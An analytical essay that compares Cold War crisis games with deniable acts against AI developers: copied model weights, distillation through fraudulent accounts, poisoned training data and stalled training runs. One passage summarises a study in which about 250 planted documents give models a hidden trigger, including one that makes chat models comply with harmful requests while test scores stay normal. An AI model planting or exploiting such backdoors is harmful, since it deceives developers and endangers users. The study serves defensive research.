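# Visible moves in Cold War crisis games and deniable acts in AI crises

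## What is a crisis game, and what makes a move visible or deniable?

A crisis game is an exercise in which teams playing governments decide, in rounds and under an umpire, how to act in an invented crisis. American researchers developed the form in the 1950s, and by the early 1960s the Pentagon was running such games for generals, White House advisers and the director of the CIA. People associate these games with moves that everyone can see and trace to a government, such as a mobilization, a blockade or an air strike. A crisis over advanced artificial intelligence might depend on acts that are harder to see or trace. Someone might copy a company's most capable model or tamper with the next one's training data, or an expensive project might fail for reasons its engineers cannot explain, and no government says anything. Whether the old games can teach anything about such a crisis depends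 on how they worked and on what "visible" means.

### How a game runs

*Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959) defines a political game as one in which individuals play the role of governments dealing with international problems, so that the organizers can simulate how states interact. Lincoln Bloomfield, a political scientist, ran the games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He called them political games or political exercises, and the Pentagon later preferred "politico-military game"; "crisis game" covers them all. He distinguished them from traditional war games, in which material factors such as the number of ships tend to decide the result and somebody wins. In a political game, human judgment counts for more, and victory "is not a very meaningful concept".

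Bloomfield (1961), in *The Political Exercise*, described almost hour by hour a game held in September 1960 at Endicott House in Dedham, Massachusetts. His small staff wrote a ten-page scenario paper on the state of the world one year ahead, along with fact sheets on treaties and the local armed forces, which the players received a week early. The players learned of the crisis itself only on the first morning. In the scenario, a revolt had broken out against the pro-Western rulers of an underdeveloped country. The Soviet Union had backed the rebels at once, and the head of the threatened government had called the whole revolt a Soviet conspiracy and asked Washington for help.

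Two teams of seven then went to separate rooms, with Blue playing the United States and Red the Soviet Union. Each had five players, a military adviser and a rapporteur who kept the record. Red had instructions to behave as the Kremlin probably would, while Blue could try policies that the real administration might never have adopted. The teams had no direct contact. Each wrote down its estimate of the situation, its goals and the contingencies it foresaw, and then its first moves. The moves were short typed statements, communiqués and diplomatic messages, on red paper for Red and blue paper for Blue.

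All of this paper went to Control, the umpire team, which at Endicott House consisted of two umpires and five consultants. They judged whether each move was plausible, worked out its results, and decided how the rest of the world would respond. They also chose which intelligence reports each side would receive. They then wrote up the new situation on white paper and sent it to the two rooms to start the next round. The game had one round on the first day, two on the second, and one on the third. On the fourth morning everyone met for a critique, where the players could compare strategies and hear what the other side had been trying to do. Bloomfield had written in 1959 that most people who had taken part in such games thought this session was perhaps the most valuable part.

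A team in a crisis game never observes its opponent and instead reads what the umpires, known as Control, have written. At Endicott House, members of Control sat in both team rooms and reported back, so Control knew of plans that neither side had yet carried out. The teams could stamp a document "Game Classified", but Control kept the right to leak it where a leak seemed plausible. Most moves reached the other side only at the end of the round, though a move that changed the whole situation, such as a commitment of forces, went across at once.

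Control could also push players toward certain choices. The organizers wanted to study the use of force, but both teams kept avoiding a military confrontation. So the umpires moved the game's calendar forward thirty days overnight and presented both sides with a collapse of their positions unless they at least considered sending troops. One umpire said afterwards that they had accelerated this crisis rather than invented it. That may be true, but anyone who cites a game as evidence of how officials respond to some kind of act needs to ask first what Control let the players see and how hard it pressured them.

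Players misread each other even with a full account of the other side's moves. Bloomfield counted the misunderstandings between the teams among the most intriguing results of the 1960 game, and one participant remarked on how long a team could follow a strategy that its enemy did not understand. A government can know what its opponent did and still be wrong about why. When an act has no known author, the government also has to work out who was responsible.

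### From RAND to the Pentagon

Bloomfield reported that the German army's academy held joint military and political games in the early 1930s, including one about Poland, and that in the summer of 1941 a Japanese institute gamed the attack on the United States. American games began later, at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in California that worked for the US Air Force. In *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, Goldhamer and Speier (1959) wrote that RAND's social scientists had been developing the procedure for five years, so the work began in about 1954.

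RAND had two rival versions of the crisis game. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a 2021 article based on RAND's archives, the mathematicians built a "Cold War Game" that tried to reduce political behavior to quantities fit for game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice. In one play of it, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a made-up Middle East, then occupied both. The social scientists responded with a game that had realistic countries and free discussion, and nobody ever used a nuclear weapon in it. The article attributes this to the realism, which it says made players feel the weight of their decisions. That is plausible, but the games differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate a cause. The social scientists' version was the one that spread to universities and the State Department.

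RAND's format had two non-playing teams. The umpires ruled on the moves that players submitted. A separate team, which RAND called "nature", introduced new facts and new crises elsewhere in the world and, in Bloomfield's words, stirred up the mud when things got slow. So from the beginning, a player could receive news of an event that no other player had ordered.

In MIT's first game, in 1958, ten teams dealt with a coup in Poland. Bloomfield's partner at MIT was Thomas Schelling, who had worked on games at RAND and later won a Nobel prize. Hanfling's *Reviving war-game scholarship at MIT* cites a history by the political scientist Reid Pauly that traces modern war-gaming methods in large part to Bloomfield and his MIT colleagues. But Bloomfield called RAND the pioneer.

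By the end of 1964, MIT had held nine games with 148 senior participants from government, the military, universities and private life. Barringer and Whaley (1965), in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, received replies from 82 of them. Nearly two thirds described their involvement as extreme or intense. They mostly gained a sharper sense of things they already knew, and what they gained depended heavily on what they had brought to the game. A fifth complained about scenarios set several years in the future. In an unfamiliar world, players fell back on their assumptions about the present one. Designers of games set amid more powerful AI should expect the same, since officials who have spent their careers on troop movements will tend to look for them.

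The Joint War Games Agency produced the Pentagon's games. It was under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, according to the CIA's *Liaison With Joint War Games Agency* (1965). Its best-known series, Sigma, dealt with Vietnam and ran from 1962 to 1967. In *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam*, Schneider and Ganz (2024) list the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay among the players, and report that almost 1,000 man-hours of work went into each game.

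The format had changed little by the time it reached Washington. In the first Sigma game of 1964, according to the Hoover Institution, which holds many of the records, Blue stood for the United States and South Vietnam, Red for North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, and Yellow for communist China. Teams sent written messages with their military and political actions, and Control assessed these and updated the scenario. The archive's entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Game Outline* lists four days of play in April 1964, about fifteen players per team, and two rounds, which the Pentagon called "moves". It also records "free adjudication", which means that the umpires settled results by their own judgment, not a rule book. The game in the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* had three rounds in five days, and its players were officers from lieutenant colonel to major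 general and civilians of similar standing. Games for more senior people took place three or four times a year.

These exercises left detailed records. The record of one 1966 game, whose third volume is the *SIGMA I-66 Final Report*, contains a fact book, the opening scenarios, the teams' messages, Control's projections and a transcript of the senior critique. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of this kind to work out why players held back from nuclear attack. Researchers can also use such records to check which moves the players made and which of those the other side could see.

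### Noticed, identified, admitted

"Visible" can mean that someone noticed an act, that someone identified who did it, or that whoever did it admitted it. An act can be visible in one of these senses but not in another.

An overt act is visible, and its author is known. The author usually admits it, since there is little left to hide, but a government can bomb a camp with its own aircraft and decline to comment. In a covert act, the author stays hidden, though everyone may see the effects. A clandestine act is meant to go unnoticed, so if it succeeds, the victim never asks who did it. Covert and clandestine acts are both deniable as long as the author can plausibly disown them. Cold War players would have understood these terms. Schneider and Ganz quote the director of a 1964 Sigma game on commando raids against North Vietnam, "overt or covert".

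The answers depend on who gives them. A victim's intelligence service may be fairly sure of a culprit whom the public has never heard of, while its allies may want better proof. The answers also change over time. If an investigator finds traces of a clandestine act, the act is no longer secret, but the culprit's identity may be. Further evidence may reveal that too, whatever the culprit says in public. The second question seldom has a clear yes-or-no answer, because attribution, the judgment of who carried out an act, comes with a degree of confidence. Even a confident attribution can be wrong, for instance after a false flag, an act designed to put the blame on someone else.

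Applying the three questions to AI requires some technical background. A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. The original stays in place and keeps working, so copying it need not leave anything missing.

A training run is the computing job that produces those numbers. Software starts with roughly random weights, feeds the model large amounts of data, and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. For the largest models, this keeps thousands of specialized chips busy for weeks or months. A "stalled run" is one that stops, slows down or yields a worse model than its developer expected, whatever the cause. One possible cause is poisoned training, in which someone plants data or alters code so that the model learns something its developer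 did not intend, though a poisoned run can also look normal.

Five examples show how the answers come out in the ordinary case:

| Event | Did anyone notice? | Is the author identified? | Does the author admit it? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval blockade | Yes; ships have to know of it for it to work | Yes | Yes, normally by proclamation | Overt |
| Air strike | Yes | Usually | Usually | Overt |
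| Unclaimed sabotage | Yes, once someone finds the damage and sees that it was deliberate | Not at first, perhaps never | No | Covert |
| Copied model weights | Perhaps never | Not unless someone discovers the copying | No | Clandestine |
| Training run that failed by itself | Yes, the failure | There is no author | There is nothing to admit | Not an act |

The entries are only typical cases. A government could announce that it had stolen a model, and an air strike by an unmarked drone may go unclaimed for years. The blockade is at the top because it cannot work in secret, whereas copied weights are at least as useful to the thief if nobody finds out about the theft.

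The run that failed by itself fits none of the definitions, because nobody did anything. It belongs in the table because the developer may be unable to distinguish it from a sabotaged run. All three questions assume that somebody acted, which is obvious in a blockade but has to be established first when a training run stalls. A government may already be deciding whether to retaliate before anyone knows. A player in a RAND-style game would be in the same position. If Control reports on its next sheet of white paper that Blue's training run has stalled, Blue can't tell from that report whether Red ordered it or "nature" caused it.

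## How far were Cold War games really limited to visible moves?

One way to test the claim is to list the moves in a game's record and check whether the other side could see each one and knew who had made it. In the publicly available records, players mostly chose moves that met both conditions. But at least one set of rules allowed covert moves, and in the Pentagon's Vietnam games deniable acts were part of the problem that players had to solve.

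### Three imaginary crises in Europe

Averch and Lavin (1964), in *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, described three games that RAND had recently run under its contract with the Air Force. Each dealt with a different European crisis set between 1966 and 1969, again with Blue against Red. The players could escalate to limited war, with or without tactical nuclear weapons, or to general war.

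The North Flank Exercise came first, with 17 participants over two afternoons. The teams met separately for about an hour, then gathered in one room, where each side revealed its plans to the other and Control ruled on what would have happened. A team planning a secret act would have had to announce it to the victim. Averch and Lavin considered the open session one of the game's serious defects, because what a team heard there affected its next round of supposedly secret planning.

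RAND's designers changed the rules for the Central Front Exercise, which ran for five mornings. The teams now stayed apart and sent their plans only to Control. A move could be "military, diplomatic, economic, psychological, covert, overt", or even a covert move that the team meant to leak. So at least some Cold War games allowed hidden acts.

The players seem to have made little use of this freedom. In the North Flank and Central Front crises, Red took territory by force or tried to change the legal status of Berlin without American consent. It also wrote to Blue's main allies, asking them to press Washington to back down. Both teams took local military action and warned in general terms that a local fight could turn into a general war. Averch and Lavin write that military actions "were not permitted to speak for themselves". The teams sent a diplomatic note with each one, stating what they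 had done and why, which made the action very hard to deny.

Averch and Lavin don't describe any covert move that a team ordered. This is only weak evidence that the teams ordered none, since the two were writing about method and left the substance of the games to later reports. But their account of the teams' aims points the same way. In all three games, Blue wanted above all to show its will to defend its position in Europe and how it rated its own power. It would have refused even a full return to the previous situation if Red had offered this as a way to start negotiations, because going back with Red's permission would have shown weakness. A team with that aim has little use for an act that nobody can trace to it.

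Red and Blue also had no deniable way to communicate. They could exchange only formal notes and "hot-line" messages, all of which passed through Control. They had no private talks between ambassadors and no informal agents whose words a government could later disown. Averch and Lavin pointed out that real governments in a crisis are always in contact through such channels.

Evidence from the Pentagon's games is consistent with this. Pauly found that players held back from nuclear attack partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, and also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better. The first two reasons depend on others knowing who launched. In the spring of 1967 the Pentagon ran two senior games at the same time, BETA I and BETA II. According to the archive's entry for the *SIGMA II-67 and BETA I Game Report*, they explored the consequences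 of American and Soviet deployments of strategic weapons, especially defenses against ballistic missiles. Programs of that size are hard to hide, and nobody doubts whose they are. But a team in a game about visible deployments can still make a hidden move.

### Infiltration and raids in the Vietnam games

The Sigma games on Vietnam are the best evidence against the claim that Cold War games were limited to visible moves. They dealt with a war that consisted largely of deniable acts. Hanoi, for example, denied that its army was in the South.

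The game director who wrote in 1964 of commando raids, "overt or covert", listed them with air attacks as things South Vietnam could do to the North. He thought the North could probably absorb any number of raids or air attacks and still keep up its pressure on the South. So covert raids were an ordinary option, familiar enough to need no explanation. He judged overt and covert raids the same way because he was asking how much punishment North Vietnam could take, and for that purpose it didn't matter whether anyone could prove who had delivered it.

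Attribution also came up. The official report on the first Sigma game of 1964, which Schneider and Ganz quote, said that an American escalation would need strong backing from Congress and the public. Among the obstacles it listed "obvious difficulties in determining the extent of Communist involvement". The report was warning that a government may have trouble establishing what its opponent has done. But the doubt was about the extent of the involvement, since the Pentagon knew which government was behind the Viet Cong.

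Later that year a second group of senior officials played out an American escalation. Robert Johnson, the former State Department official who had conducted the game, eventually made the results public in detail, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported on them in *1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (1985). According to the newspaper, Johnson recalled that Hanoi answered American pressure by sending more troops into the South. The American team kept bombing the North while the situation in South Vietnam grew worse than ever. Bombing was about the most visible move the Americans had, and Hanoi did better by responding with a move it could deny.

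Other games had hidden acts in their subject matter. Mandel (1977), in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises*, compared games from RAND and MIT with some he had run himself, including two at the CIA. His examples of crises in the MIT games were an internal conflict in Angola, a Venezuelan government friendly to Castro, an Indian insurgency and Chinese infiltration of Burma. Infiltration is hidden by definition, and a foreign government could have been secretly involved in any of the others. The RAND games in his sample were more straightforward, with a Soviet invasion of China, Soviet attacks in the Middle East and tension between India and Pakistan.

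Even the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 began with a clandestine act. Averch and Lavin quote President Kennedy's later remark that Khrushchev must have thought he could place the missiles in secret. Once the Americans found them, however, they needed no investigation to learn whose they were. Much the same was true of infiltration in Vietnam, where evidence that it was happening was also evidence of who was behind it. A Cold War government could often hide an act for a while, but once others discovered the act, they usually knew who was responsible. By contrast, a company may discover that model weights have been copied and still have no idea who did it.

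The moves and options that these documents name sort as follows:

| Move | Game | Evidence that a team made it | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking territory or changing the status of Berlin | RAND, North Flank and Central Front | Red did one or the other | Overt |
| Local military action with an explanatory note | RAND, all three | Both teams did this | Overt |
| General warning of a wider war | RAND, all three | Both teams did this | Overt |
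| Appeals to Blue's allies to restrain Washington | RAND | Red did this repeatedly | Overt, at least to the allies |
| Covert moves, including ones meant to leak | RAND, Central Front | The rules allowed them; Averch and Lavin give no example | Covert |
| Bombing of North Vietnam | Sigma series | Blue did this throughout the series | Overt |
| Commando raids on North Vietnam | Sigma, 1964 | The game director discussed them | Overt or covert |
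| More troops into South Vietnam | Pentagon game, late summer 1964 | Hanoi's side did this | Deniable, with one obvious suspect |

This short list comes from a handful of games and favors what the people who wrote about them thought worth mentioning. A proper count would require reading the players' messages, which survive for some games. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, for example, contains both the messages and the critique.

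### Schelling on meteors and mischief

People who designed crisis games also thought about acts by unknown parties. In September 1960, the month of the Endicott House game, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Thomas Schelling's essay on accidental war, *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, which an Air Force magazine reprinted that December. Schelling (1960) complained that novelists had so far been more explicit in public than analysts about how such a war might begin. In his retelling of Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, and then a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv. The British and Americans make threatening gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia. Survivors in Australia later think that the decision to retaliate against Russia was wrong.

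Schelling's list of possible triggers includes seagulls or meteors that look like aircraft or missiles on a radar screen. An unstable officer might also slip through an air force's screening, or a petty dictator might set off a nuclear explosion. Schelling writes that an enemy's decision to attack could be "engineered by somebody's mischief", and elsewhere mentions mischief by a third party, but he never defines the word. He does not spell out the case of a third country staging an attack so that two others go to war, though that is a natural reading. Some triggers on his list, such as a meteor, involve no act by anyone.

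Schelling argued that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A strange signal on a radar screen is harmless if the people watching it can safely wait. They can't if striking first gives an enormous advantage, because an attack they fail to forestall might destroy their weapons on the ground. Each side also knows that the other is under this pressure, which gives it another reason to hurry. Schelling therefore preferred forces that could survive a surprise attack, such as missiles in hardened sites or on submarines, to forces that relied on warning. A government with such forces can take a few minutes to check where an accident or mischief came from, and its enemy, knowing this, can be calmer too. He also wanted the two powers to be able to assure each other that neither was treating an incident as more than an accident, even if they couldn't yet say what kind of accident it was.

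Schelling, one of the people who did most to shape American crisis games, clearly saw the problem of an unidentified attack, and analysts took it up again in a 1974 study. But his essay is not evidence that any team at MIT or in the Pentagon ever had to respond to a bomb of unknown origin in a game.

### Why players chose moves that others could see

The rules allowed covert moves, but the RAND teams apparently made little use of them, partly because of how the games worked. Small teams wrote the moves, and they wrote about what they knew. Averch and Lavin observed that such a team lacks professional knowledge of many kinds of international action and has little incentive to try unfamiliar ones. An Air Force planner can write a one-line order to move a squadron, but he would need to know how subversion is done to write a plausible operation against a foreign ministry.

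Games were also short. The Pentagon's first Sigma game had four rounds, according to the archive's entry for the *SIGMA I-62 Final Report*, and the April 1964 game had only two. A team that starts a slow operation in the first of two rounds will see at most one report of its results. Averch and Lavin thought that players neglected some kinds of action because the effects were diffuse and came late, which made them seem inconsequential. Control could have helped by moving the calendar forward several months at a time, but the players thought it unrealistic to hold them to their plans for more than a short period, since a real government would have kept revising its plans as news came in.

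A team could still pursue a slow strategy in a short game. Schneider and Ganz report that in the 1962 Sigma game, the Red team said it aimed to win even if that took years, while Blue's aim seemed to be not to lose. Red could play this way because time favored it and the war in the South was already under way, so it didn't have to start something new and wait for it to work.

Control's updates favored visible moves for a different reason. An update has to give the players something to respond to. If a clandestine operation by Red goes undetected, the next paper Blue receives contains nothing new, and the senior officials playing Blue have nothing to discuss. Umpires in these games worked hard to avoid that. In the North Flank Exercise, Control spent the second morning designing developments that would force the players to sharpen their policies.

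Limited communication between the RAND teams made matters worse. Teams sent diplomatic notes together with military moves because a note alone tended to look weak and a move alone could mean almost anything. Attempts to calm the crisis by waiting also looked weak. Averch and Lavin concluded that the limits on information made players resort to moves specifically to signal their intentions and capabilities. Firmer signals made each side believe the other was more willing to escalate.

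The format only partly explains why the moves were visible. Averch and Lavin argued that a real government has good reason to combine force with an explanation, because this shows both resolve and a willingness to negotiate, and leaves the next decision to the adversary. The sponsor also mattered, perhaps as much as the number of rounds. RAND wanted to infer from these games what military forces a crisis would require, and the results included a list of needs such as faster supply lines and quick redeployment of air and ground units. A game designed to find out which forces the Air Force will need is going to produce moves that use forces. With a different sponsor and players from an intelligence service, the same format might have produced many more hidden moves.

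### The umpire who knew everything

Players sometimes acted on false beliefs. In RAND's third game, the South Flank Exercise, for example, Red tried to exploit a crisis between two smaller countries. Blue learned that an important third country had not replied to its diplomatic note, while Red learned that the same country's loyalties were wavering. Blue drew its own conclusions from the silence and acted on them. Red told Control it was ready to accept Blue's terms.

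That would have ended the game, so Control made the third country behave in a way that kept the crisis going. Both teams' inferences turned out to be wrong, "but only because of CONTROL moves after the fact", as Averch and Lavin put it. Control decided what the third country would do only after hearing how the teams had interpreted the earlier reports.

Control directed the game and played every country except the two principals, with complete information from both sides. Averch and Lavin called this "omniscience" and thought it did some harm. Control tended to cut off sources of information that real governments would have had, so some misperceptions between the teams lasted longer than seemed natural. In the South Flank Exercise, Blue's military advisers found that they saw Red only through two filters, Control and their own political leaders.

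Teams in these games could hide covert moves from each other but not from Control, so someone always knew what had happened, however badly a team misread it. If a bridge blew up, either the other team had ordered it or Control had added it. If RAND's "nature" team had introduced a bad harvest, the umpires would know that too. The players could learn the truth at the closing critique.

In a crisis over a stalled training run, there may be nobody who knows everything that happened. The developer may not know why the run failed. Each rival government knows whether it was responsible, assuming its agencies tell it everything, but it can't rule out the others. If the cause was a hardware fault or an engineer's bad choice, nobody has a secret to reveal, and there may never be a meeting where someone explains the failure. The RAND rules for covert moves do not cover this case, because they begin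 with a team that decides to act.

### What "mostly" rests on

"Mostly visible" is a fair description of the moves in RAND's three European games, and may even be too cautious. In the Vietnam games, it fits only the American side. Blue, the American team, bombed in game after game, while its opponents relied on a slow war inside South Vietnam that Hanoi could disown. The view that Cold War games were about visible moves therefore partly reflects how Americans played them.

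Both judgments depend on a small part of the record. When Mandel did his research in the 1970s, the RAND and MIT games were the only unclassified ones played at a professional level. He had seen transcripts of the Pentagon's games as an intern at the CIA, but they were highly classified. Much more material has become available since then. The Hoover Institution's *Historical Games & Materials* collection held 73 items when its website was still a test version, and 14 of them listed the Joint War Games Agency as the issuing body. Some games account for more than one item. The agency would have run about twenty senior games between 1962 and 1967 alone, at three or four a year, not counting games for less senior officers.

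Some files remain closed. The Johnson presidential library's entry for the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS -- TAU I-67, Game Documentation, 1/67* (1967) marks the folder as restricted for national security reasons and doesn't show what kind of moves the players made. Declassification probably favors records of visible moves, because a reviewer in 2026 has little reason to protect an imaginary blockade from the 1960s and more reason to protect a discussion of how the United States might sabotage another country without being caught. If reviewers have worked that way, the open records make the old games look more limited to visible moves than they were.

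## What can be done to an AI program without its author being known?

Someone can copy an AI developer's model weights, poison its training or stall a training run, and each of these can look like ordinary business or bad luck. Unlike a team in a Cold War game, the developer has no umpire who knows whether a setback was an attack. It must work that out from server logs, error messages and its model's behavior.

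### A stolen model

In a 2024 report on protecting a model's weights, RAND called them the crown jewels of a developer's work, because a thief gets the benefit of all the data, research and computing that went into them. Copying the weights leaves the originals in place, so the victim might at most find a trace in its logs, such as an unusually large transfer or an account opening files its user didn't normally need. Such a trace doesn't prove theft, because engineers also back models up, move them between data centers and send them to partners for testing.

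*Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a RAND report co-written by its chief executive, counts 38 distinct routes to a model's weights. The report also ranks possible attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations, and describes five levels of security. These rankings matter for attribution as well as defense. If a company's security would stop everyone except the best-equipped intelligence services, a theft narrows the suspects to a few governments. If its security is poor, a criminal gang or a resentful employee could have done it, so the theft alone is little evidence of who was responsible.

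The first sign of a theft may be a rival's release of a model that is better than anyone expected. But the rival could also have built such a model without stealing anything. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. On that trend, a rival that starts sixteen months later needs about a quarter of the computing to reach the same performance.

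Ideas can also leak without being stolen, when employees reveal them in casual conversation, at conferences and in social life. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exploiting human and organizational weaknesses as highly feasible for every class of attacker. A company can monitor the servers that hold its model weights, but research ideas are also in documents, chats and people's heads, where nobody logs who learned what.

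If investigators can get hold of the rival's model, they can compare it with the original. Chinese courts relied on such a comparison in a dispute over an app feature that turned faces into comic-book drawings, according to *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from the Beijing party committee's rule-of-law office. One company launched its feature in June 2020, and a competitor launched a very similar one seven weeks later. The competitor said an outside firm had developed its model independently. Technical experts found that the two features' drawings had the same flaws and that the models' internal structure and layer data closely matched. The competitor could have had access to the original, and it produced no adequate records of its own development work. The court concluded that the competitor had used the plaintiff's model and awarded 1.5 million yuan plus costs, and a higher court upheld the ruling.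 OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the ruling as the country's first to protect a model's structure and parameters under the law on unfair competition.

The plaintiff had this evidence because the competitor put its model in a public app and then had to answer to a court. If a government ran a stolen model on its own servers, for its own engineers, investigators would have no second model to examine.

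In February 2026, American developers accused Chinese rivals of copying their models by distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers and can be done without access to the stronger model's weights. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleged in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Three American developers made such disclosures that month, according to Just Security, an online journal on law and national security. One of them, OpenAI, told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

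Mass querying looks to the victim like customers asking questions. Anthropic gave the example of a request for careful data analysis, which would seem harmless unless variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from coordinated accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed such requests with unrelated ones from other customers. Distillation is also a standard technique that companies use on their own models. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where theft ends and normal practice begins.

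Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence. It relied on internet addresses, technical details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behavior. It traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

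This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but outsiders can't check the logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports the export controls that it says its findings justify. The evidence also doesn't establish whether any government asked for the companies' copying or knew about it. And Anthropic had an advantage that a victim of weight theft may lack, because all 16 million of those exchanges passed through its own systems, while someone who steals weights may need to get in only once.

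### Poisoned training

The poisoning that most concerns security researchers plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model's input contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Until someone uses the trigger, the model works, and the developer sees nothing unusual in it or its training run.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much planted data this takes. They asked whether a fixed number of documents might be enough. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models safer because even a small percentage of an enormous dataset is an impractical amount of text to plant.

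They trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text and trained each combination three times, for 72 models in total. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

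The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model, but this made no difference to the result. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the larger model's training text.

The pattern held for other behaviors. The team trained a partly trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. They also further trained two existing chat models to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. One of these chat models did about as well on standard tests after poisoning as it did after the same training with clean data, so test scores alone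 would not have alerted a developer to the poisoning.

The study is good evidence that a small amount of text can poison a model, but weaker evidence that a backdoor would still work in a finished product. Its largest model is about a thirtieth the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and the team tested only simple behaviors. The models the team trained from scratch never went through the safety training that a commercial model gets afterwards. Earlier research on whether backdoors survive that training is inconclusive, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack. In their own experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

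Souly and colleagues described two kinds of defense, filtering the data before training and searching the finished model for hidden behavior, and left both for further research. Some basic precautions were still only recommendations in July 2026, when *Red Kraken*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, urged the US government to require military logistics contractors to record where their data came from and to test whether they could return to an earlier version of a model. The article reported on an exercise in which an AI program playing China switched from disrupting ports to corrupting the data behind American logistics software, including training data.

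A developer who finds behavior that looks like a backdoor can't assume that someone planted it. Public web text contains broken pages, spam and machine-generated nonsense, and a model may learn an odd association from any of it. Engineers expect bad data and sometimes skip a batch of text that destabilizes a training run, without asking who wrote it. A poisoned page differs from a corrupted one in that someone made it that way on purpose, which may not be apparent from the page.

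The developer might discover the poisoning while inspecting the data, or years later when someone uses the trigger, or never. Its one advantage is that it can go on examining the data and the model for as long as it keeps them, while the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents in advance. The developer might trace the documents to a website or an account, but not necessarily to whoever was behind it. There are fewer suspects if the poison was in the smaller datasets that companies commission from contractors for the later stages of training, because a contractor should know who wrote what.

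### A training run that stalls

A stalled training run is easy to notice, but it is hard to tell whether the stall means anything, because large runs break down often. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs, the specialized chips that do the computation. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, and the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

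Smaller runs fail too. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, collects figures for BLOOM and for Meta's earlier OPT model, and *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware trouble on a run with an open model. Dividing by the number of chips makes the figures easier to compare:

| Model | GPUs | Reported failures | Failures per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|---|
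| BLOOM | 384 | 1 to 2 GPU failures a week | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| K2 | 480 | Hardware trouble almost every week | About 0.3 |
| OPT | 992 | Over 40 interruptions in two weeks | About 2.9 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days | About 0.5 |

The four sources count different things, so the last column is only a rough guide. But Llama 3's chips don't seem to have been unusually unreliable. There were a great many of them, and one failed GPU can stop the whole job.

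If a saboteur had added one failure a day to the Llama 3 run, the engineers would have had about 61 unexpected stops in an average week instead of 54. If failures are independent, a weekly total varies by about 7 through chance alone, so the extra failures wouldn't have stood out. Slowdowns are also common. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a finding that network problems slow 40 to 50% of large training jobs, by 15 to 35% on average.

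Newer figures come from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in three months across 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. About 17% were deliberate restarts, in which engineers stopped a job to change the code or the data. Another 11% were failures without a clear error message, where a job hung, slowed down or began to produce meaningless numbers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) sets ByteDance's totals beside a single run on 9,600 GPUs, which makes them look like that run's failures, but they cover the whole platform. The same paper points out that ByteDance's monitoring looks for sudden jumps in a model's error, which appear only after the fault has affected the training.

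ByteDance can usually trace a failure within minutes if it produces a clear error, but other failures take longer. Wan and colleagues describe a hung job that took over an hour and a half to diagnose by hand. In another case, a chip occasionally computed wrong answers without reporting a fault, and they needed more than eight hours of testing to find the machines responsible.

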